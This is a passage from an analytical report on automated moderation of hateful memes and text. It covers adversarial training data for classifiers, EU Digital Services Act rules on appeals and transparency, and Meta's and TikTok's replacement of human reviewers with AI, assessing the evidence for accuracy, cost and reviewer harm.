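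Testing every model on the same texts avoids some of these problems. On the test entries from round 4, the first two models both had a macro-F1 of 60.9, the third scored 74.8 and the fourth 76.0. Adding the texts that annotators invented in round 1 therefore brought no gain on the more realistic ones. Most of the benefit came from round 2. A model trained only on that round's roughly 8,000 training entries scored 74.9, almost as high as the fourth model, which was trained on hundreds of thousands. The altered copies may explain this gain, but round 2 also introduced the list of known weaknesses, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

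Vidgen and colleagues also report that accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, rose from 60% for their first model to 95% for their fourth. Perspective scored 77%. This is the paper's most impressive result, but probably not the best guide to performance against evaders. They acknowledge that the weaknesses they listed resemble those HateCheck tests, and that a high score shows only that a model lacks those particular weaknesses.

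The experiment helped least with implied abuse. The models missed 40.1% of entries expressing subtle hostility in round 2 and 44.5% in round 4, while the figure for threats stayed at about 18%. People also found the later entries harder to label. Agreement between annotators, on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4. Annotators' habits also caused a problem, as a model performed substantially worse on texts by people whose work it had not trained on. About half of each test set came from such people, which was sensible because the model will not have trained on real evaders' work either.

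*EvoHarmBench* gave three small models extra training on ordinary labelled posts, not on texts that people had written to fool them, and then attacked the models with software that kept rewriting each text. The training barely reduced successful attacks, but because the method was different, this result may not contradict the gains described above. Vidgen's final model still missed nearly a third of the hateful entries that people wrote to fool it. Human-written attacks can therefore improve a model without making it hard to evade, and a platform that uses them has to keep paying for new ones. Vidgen's project took twenty people, working varying hours, four months.

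Lykouris and Weng propose a newer way to choose what reviewers should label, one that takes less reviewer time. Their system reserves a place in the queue for a post whose label would help the model judge later posts of the same kind, even if the post itself is not worth a review. That post goes ahead of the others, but the system holds only one at a time, so the others are delayed very little. In simulations, this worked better than choosing posts only by whether they merited review themselves.

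The method should help with a disguise that looks unfamiliar, because the model has few labels for similar posts and its estimate will register as uncertain. It would do much less about a disguise that resembles a common kind of harmless post, because the model already has many labels marking such posts as harmless. Lykouris and Weng criticise platforms that set aside a fixed share of reviewers to label posts separately, since this wastes capacity at busy times. That is a fair point about efficiency, but if those reviewers label a random sample, their findings don't depend on the model's uncertainty estimates, which is probably worth some wasted capacity when people are trying to evade moderation.

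Writing replies to memes by hand is slow. For *MemeGuard* (2024), Jha, Jain and colleagues had three students write replies to 1,000 bullying memes, to test software that answers such memes instead of removing them. Each reply took six to eight minutes, so the full set took 100 to 133 hours, not including checking. The students also needed four rounds of practice, during which experts' average rating of their replies' adequacy rose from 2.59 to 4.81. The researchers stopped at 1,000 because of the time and expense. Good replies could reduce the harm from memes that a platform decides not to remove, but somebody still has to find those memes first.

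### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows platforms to automate their first decision about a post, but requires them to involve people when a user complains about the result. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the 2022 regulation as in force.

Article 20, in the text from the Council of the EU, gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, whether they reported a post or had one removed. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform must not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". If someone in the EU reports a cartoon as illegal Holocaust denial and the platform leaves it up, they can complain, and the platform can no longer lawfully use automation alone to decide that complaint. Abuse that automated moderation missed can therefore reach a human reviewer, although the wording doesn't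 specify how closely staff must examine each case.

Article 17 requires platforms to explain restrictions to the users they affect. The explanation must identify the law or rule behind the decision, give the facts the platform relied on, and disclose whether automation was used to detect the post or decide on it. Demotion counts as a restriction, so a platform cannot quietly demote an EU user's abusive meme to avoid giving feedback to an evader. The article makes an exception for deceptive bulk advertising but not for abuse. But a platform can probably comply by explaining why the post broke a rule, without revealing the classifier's score or which details triggered it.

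Article 15 requires platforms to publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. It does not specify which errors to count, though it allows the European Commission to issue templates. The choice matters because evasion can affect one error rate much more than another. On the invented platform, the share of automatic removals that were wrong rises from 12.5% to 16.9% when evasion begins, while the share of abusive posts that the software misses rises from 10% to 37%. Calculating the second figure requires checking posts the software passed, which the article does not explicitly demand.

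Other parts of the Act address missed content more directly. Article 16 requires an easy way to report illegal posts. Article 22 gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", independent organisations with proven expertise, which could include specialists who recognise coded symbols. Both articles cover only illegal content, so they do not help with lawful memes that break a platform's own rules. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how deliberate manipulation of their service contributes to the spread of illegal content. Small companies are generally exempt from the rules on complaints, trusted flaggers and annual reports, but not from the duty to explain restrictions.

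These rights help more when people can use them easily. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made reporting too difficult and did not let users explain their appeals. A large platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but can avoid this by agreeing to binding changes (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Meta agreed to such changes and has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated November 30, 2026.

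According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. For memes, the text box may matter more than the reduction in clicks, because users can explain the background that makes an innocent-looking picture abusive or an alarming one harmless. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the changes superficial and notes that they don't solve wrongful account suspensions.

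In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. It does not require them to explain the removal, publish error rates or have a person hear an appeal.

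## Whether people moderate better than machines, and at what cost

Where no law requires human involvement, platforms decide how many reviewers to keep, and Meta and TikTok are both cutting theirs. Whether the cuts help evaders depends on what reviewers contribute. There are three possible reasons to keep reviewers, and each needs its own evidence. People may judge posts more accurately than software does. They may adapt faster when evaders change their methods. And a user who loses a post or an account may deserve an answer from a person, even if software makes fewer mistakes.

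### The case for automation

Volume is the most obvious argument for software. A reviewer who works 160 hours a month and spends ten seconds on each post can review 57,600 posts. At that pace, Facebook's reviewers, who numbered about 15,000 in 2023, would have seen 1.4% of its posts, and reviewing every post would have taken more than a million people.

Software is also faster and covers more languages. No human team could have blocked copies of the Christchurch video as quickly as Facebook's systems did. When Meta (2026) announced its newer AI systems in March, it said it had previously covered around 80 languages and promised to add capacity in any language as needed. A platform that relies on people has to recruit and train them first, which is a serious problem if violence breaks out where it has few reviewers.

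A model is likely to apply a rule more consistently than thousands of people do. Two of Meta's reviewers disagreed about the Pakistani politician's speech, so a user's result can depend on who reviews the post. Meta also attributed an apparent rise of about half in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in reviewer training.

But consistency can also help evaders. An alteration that gets past a model once will usually get past it again, wherever the platform uses that model. Someone who gets a meme past one human reviewer learns much less, because the next reviewer may disagree. Software faults also affect many posts at once. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period.

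According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the same quarter. Even a modest reduction of 13% would spare users nearly 7 million mistakes every three months.

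### What the work does to reviewers

Automation can also spare people from disturbing material. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university, reports that moderators for TikTok, YouTube and Meta have had to watch beheadings and child sexual abuse. Users can scroll past such videos, but moderators have to watch them to the end and work out exactly where they break a rule. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. That is serious harm, but we cannot tell how common it is without knowing how many people did the work.

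At another consultancy, some moderators became addicted to graphic content, and others moved towards extreme views after reading misinformation and hate speech every day. The shift towards extreme views may be the most relevant effect for memes, which are rarely as gruesome as videos of killings but can expose a reviewer to the same hateful claims for hours.

Meta provides counselling under a 2020 legal settlement in the United States, and it lets reviewers blur images or remove their colour. RMIT mentions a recent Australian study that casts doubt on how well these techniques work. Blurring could also affect how accurately reviewers judge memes. It can make a caption unreadable or obscure a detail that changes the meaning, but it can also reveal words hidden in a generated scene.

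Automation does not end this exposure, because people have to label the examples used to train models. According to RMIT, a 2023 investigation by *Time* found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling some of the most extreme content used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. But people need to label each example only once, and a model can apply what it learns to millions of posts, so total exposure should fall considerably.

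Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the technology writer Charles Arthur, who says critics disapprove when companies traumatise human moderators, but also complain about the loss of jobs and accountability when AI does the work. Heer agrees that both methods have serious problems, but partly blames Meta for making its platforms too large to manage.

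### What Meta's comparison measures

Meta's broadest claim for its newer systems is that they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. The wording comes from a November 2026 statement to the *Guardian*, reproduced in Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). The *Financial Times* had reported the same two figures in June, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Both sets of figures probably come from the same tests, although Meta called those tests its latest.

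Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently performs better than current methods. The company has not published how many posts it compared, how it chose them, which rules and languages they covered, or how often the human reviewers were wrong. Those reviewers could have been specialists with time to think or contractors working through a queue. Meta also does not make clear whether a "mistake" means only a wrong removal or includes abuse that stayed up.

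The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose people correctly removed 900 posts from a sample and wrongly removed 100. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the new system would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. How good that result is depends on how many posts in the sample were violations.

| Violations in the sample | People miss | The new system misses |
|---|---|---|
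| 1,200 | 300 (25%) | 210 (17.5%) |
| 3,000 | 2,100 (70%) | 2,010 (67%) |

The average also doesn't show differences between kinds of content. In March, Meta reported that an AI system had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later average includes that result, the average gain for everything else must be below 10%. Moderation of some kinds of content may have got worse.

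Poor performance against evasion could go unnoticed in the average in the same way. The invented figures below are for a sample of 10,000 violating posts, 200 of them deliberately disguised.

| Posts | People find | The new system finds |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ordinary violations | 6,880 | 7,680 |
| 200 disguised violations | 120 | 20 |
| All 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,700 |

This system finds 10% more violations than people do, but only a sixth as many of the disguised ones. Meta's real system may be better than people at finding both, but we can't tell from its published average. If Meta took its sample from the review queue, the test would contain few successfully disguised posts, because those rarely reach the queue.

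It is also unclear who decided which answers were correct. According to heise, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If experienced reviewers also set the answers for the test, a hateful code that none of them recognised would count as acceptable, and a model that allowed it would be marked correct.

### People and models on the same material

Several of the studies described earlier, all with published methods, had people and models judge the same material. On the Hateful Memes data, a model trained on the collection has almost matched the human score of 84.7%. That score measures how often annotators agreed with labels set by other people, and they disagreed on about one meme in seven. A model could therefore outscore them by learning to predict the official labels, without understanding memes any better.

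People did far better than models at reading characters hidden in generated scenes and recognising the intent of rewritten Chinese texts. Both tasks are closer to real evasion, but the comparisons favour people. Tu and colleagues tested a known weakness of vision models, and the rewritten texts in *EvoHarmBench* had already fooled a model. The *EvoHarmBench* comparison also included no harmless texts, so someone who suspected every text would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also include posts altered to fool people, such as scenes in which a slur is too faint for most viewers to notice. A busy reviewer probably won't blur or shrink every picture, but software can do this automatically.

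The cost difference depends on which people and which model a platform uses. Cao and colleagues paid roughly two cents per meme to label the Singaporean memes with GPT-4V. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on a meme costs about 17 cents in wages. At the Kenyan labellers' rate of less than $2 an hour, the same review would cost under two cents, so GPT-4V would save nothing on wages alone.

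Newer models can cost much less, at least for text. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the *HateBench* texts for less than a fifth of a cent each. The model disagreed with the human annotators on about one text in seven. If the model was wrong in most of those cases, a platform that used it to review millions of posts would save a lot of money but make hundreds of thousands of mistakes.

### Where human judgement fails

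Annotators in research projects usually have more time than platform reviewers. The annotators who built the Hateful Memes dataset spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme, though that time probably included much more than judging it. At that pace, a reviewer could handle about 356 memes in a 160-hour month. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a post has no time to look up a symbol or read the surrounding conversation, and so misses much of the context that makes human judgement valuable.

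More time would not remove all disagreement between reviewers. Even the trained annotators who worked with Vidgen and colleagues agreed less as the texts became more realistic. Having several people review each post and following the majority would make the results more stable, but it would multiply the cost and could still give the wrong answer if none of the reviewers knew a code used in the post.

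Unfamiliar codes are a problem for people as well as models. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video celebrating the Holocaust in which an everyday emoji stands for Jews because its name sounds similar. A reviewer would probably recognise the historical images in the video, but might not understand the same emoji under a harmless-looking photograph. CyberWell also warns about people who use jokes and disclaimers to make hateful posts appear acceptable, and a disclaimer can mislead a person as well as a model.

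Expertise does not prevent false positives either. Gilbert (2026) moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history, and reports in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that its moderators sometimes ban real people they mistake for bots. Gilbert also reports that users and moderators often accuse people learning English and people with disabilities of using AI. Detecting bots and AI use is a different task from detecting hate, but these cases show that careful, well-informed people can also harm innocent users when trying to detect deception.

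Reviewers may also defer to the software they are supposed to check, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose reviewers working alone would catch 80 of 100 abusive memes that a model had wrongly cleared. If they saw the model's verdict first and accepted it without checking half the time, they would catch only 40. The platform might then take their agreement as confirmation that the model was right. Hiding the verdict until reviewers have decided would avoid this, but they would lose whatever time seeing it first saves.

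### Cuts at Meta and TikTok

Meta's confidence in automation has grown quickly. In January 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, blamed automated scanning for "too many mistakes", as EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports. Meta began to rely more on users to report less severe violations. By May, it was publicly saying that language models were beginning to outperform humans in some policy areas, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025). Both statements can be true, because Kaplan was describing older systems.

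In March 2026, Meta announced that it would reduce its reliance on outside vendors over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that had supplied reviewers. Meta said that people would still make the most complex, high-impact decisions, and that it would switch to the new AI systems only after they consistently outperformed current methods.

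The *Financial Times* reported in June that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The *Financial Times*'s sources expected savings of billions of dollars and believed Meta wanted the money for its AI investments. Meta denied this and cited better quality. It also rejected employees' criticism that it was moving too quickly and measuring performance inadequately.

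In November, the *Guardian*'s Aisha Down reported employees' accounts of mass layoffs and moderation by "skeleton teams". Heer quotes a passage saying that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures and said users could appeal.

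These accounts are better evidence about staffing than about accuracy. Employees know whether their colleagues are gone, but they may hear far more about the system's failures than its successes. Their examples are also of acceptable posts the software removed, not abuse it missed. Meta has broader data but hasn't published enough of it to refute these accounts.

TikTok has announced similar cuts. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department responsible for moderation. According to RMIT, TikTok said it was adopting "the latest technological innovations" and raised the possibility of giving more work to business partners, so some of the jobs may go to other people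 rather than to AI.

The company points out that automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. Both can be right, because the remaining share could be up to 5.6 million videos that quarter, and some may have been the hardest to recognise. The figure also excludes videos that neither the software nor the moderators caught.

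### Adapting to new evasion

Lin and colleagues recommend human moderation because people try to evade detectors. Meta draws almost the opposite conclusion. Its March announcement lists areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, as better suited to technology.

Meta's argument for automation is strongest once someone has understood a new evasion method, because a platform can then update a model everywhere at once instead of retraining thousands of reviewers. Software can also combine clues that look harmless separately. In one of Meta's examples, a system blocked an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits. It also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

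Hateful memes may provide fewer such clues. A scammer needs to get money or information from a victim, which often leaves traces in links, payments and account activity. Someone can post a coded insult from an ordinary account and do nothing else unusual. Meta's success against scams is therefore weak evidence about memes whose only suspicious feature is their meaning.

People have an advantage over machines when a disguise is new but its meaning is clear to a human viewer, as with words hidden in scenery. They can recognise it without retraining and tell the platform's engineers what to look for. This doesn't require a large workforce. A small group of investigators, language specialists and people paid to attack the models might find more new methods than thousands of reviewers who have only seconds for each post. Meta says it plans to strengthen its specialised internal team, but given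 the reports of disbanded teams, it is unclear how much expertise will remain.

Cutting too many reviewers could also weaken the models over time. Meta's models learn from past human decisions, which may become a poor guide as slang and disguises change. If most new labels come from another model, Meta's models may repeat that model's mistakes.

The same problem could affect how platforms measure abuse. Meta is starting to use AI to help estimate the prevalence of rule-breaking content, and plans to include the results in future reports. This could allow larger samples and more consistent labels. But if the models that label the samples share weaknesses with those that moderate posts, an altered meme could evade both. The published estimate would then stay low as evasion increased, so it becomes more important to have regular checks by people who don't see the model's answer.

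### Answering to users

Even if automated moderation judged every newly altered meme correctly, that would not settle whether users should be able to reach a person. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lost Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements could be accurate if automated systems settle most appeals before that stage.

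Running the same model again will often repeat its mistake. A different model might catch it, especially if the user can explain the post. The argument for a human reviewer is that someone with authority can consider circumstances the rules did not anticipate, take responsibility for the decision and ask for the rule to change. But adding a person isn't enough, as human reviewers twice left the Holocaust-denial cartoon up without having to record their reasons.

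The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, focuses on this kind of accountability. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it argued that platforms, which were rapidly adopting automated moderation, should keep it temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, no longer treat automation as temporary. They call for accountability to keep pace with it in the second part of the article, which begins with leaked Meta documents about mistakes made by algorithms meant to detect terrorist content.

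The Oversight Board also accepts automation with conditions. It warned in a paper on automated enforcement (Oversight Board, 2024) that algorithms can reinforce existing biases, and urged companies to build protections for free expression and human rights into these tools early, because huge systems are difficult to change later. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to Meta's March 2026 announcement, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrong removals, better explanations and less harm to reviewers, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

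The co-chairs asked Meta to audit its models regularly, retrain them with human involvement, and publish its test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the models fail. Those results would help show whether the 13% average holds when people try to evade moderation. The co-chairs also want independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions, so their case for oversight doesn't depend on which is more accurate.

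On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which posts should go to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. It also requests research on images, video and audio, which could cover memes. CyberWell submitted its comments on coded language in response to this consultation.

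The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, based partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which gives it information that most outside researchers lack. That access would be especially useful if the Board could publish separate error rates for ordinary and deliberately disguised posts, with people and models judging the same samples.
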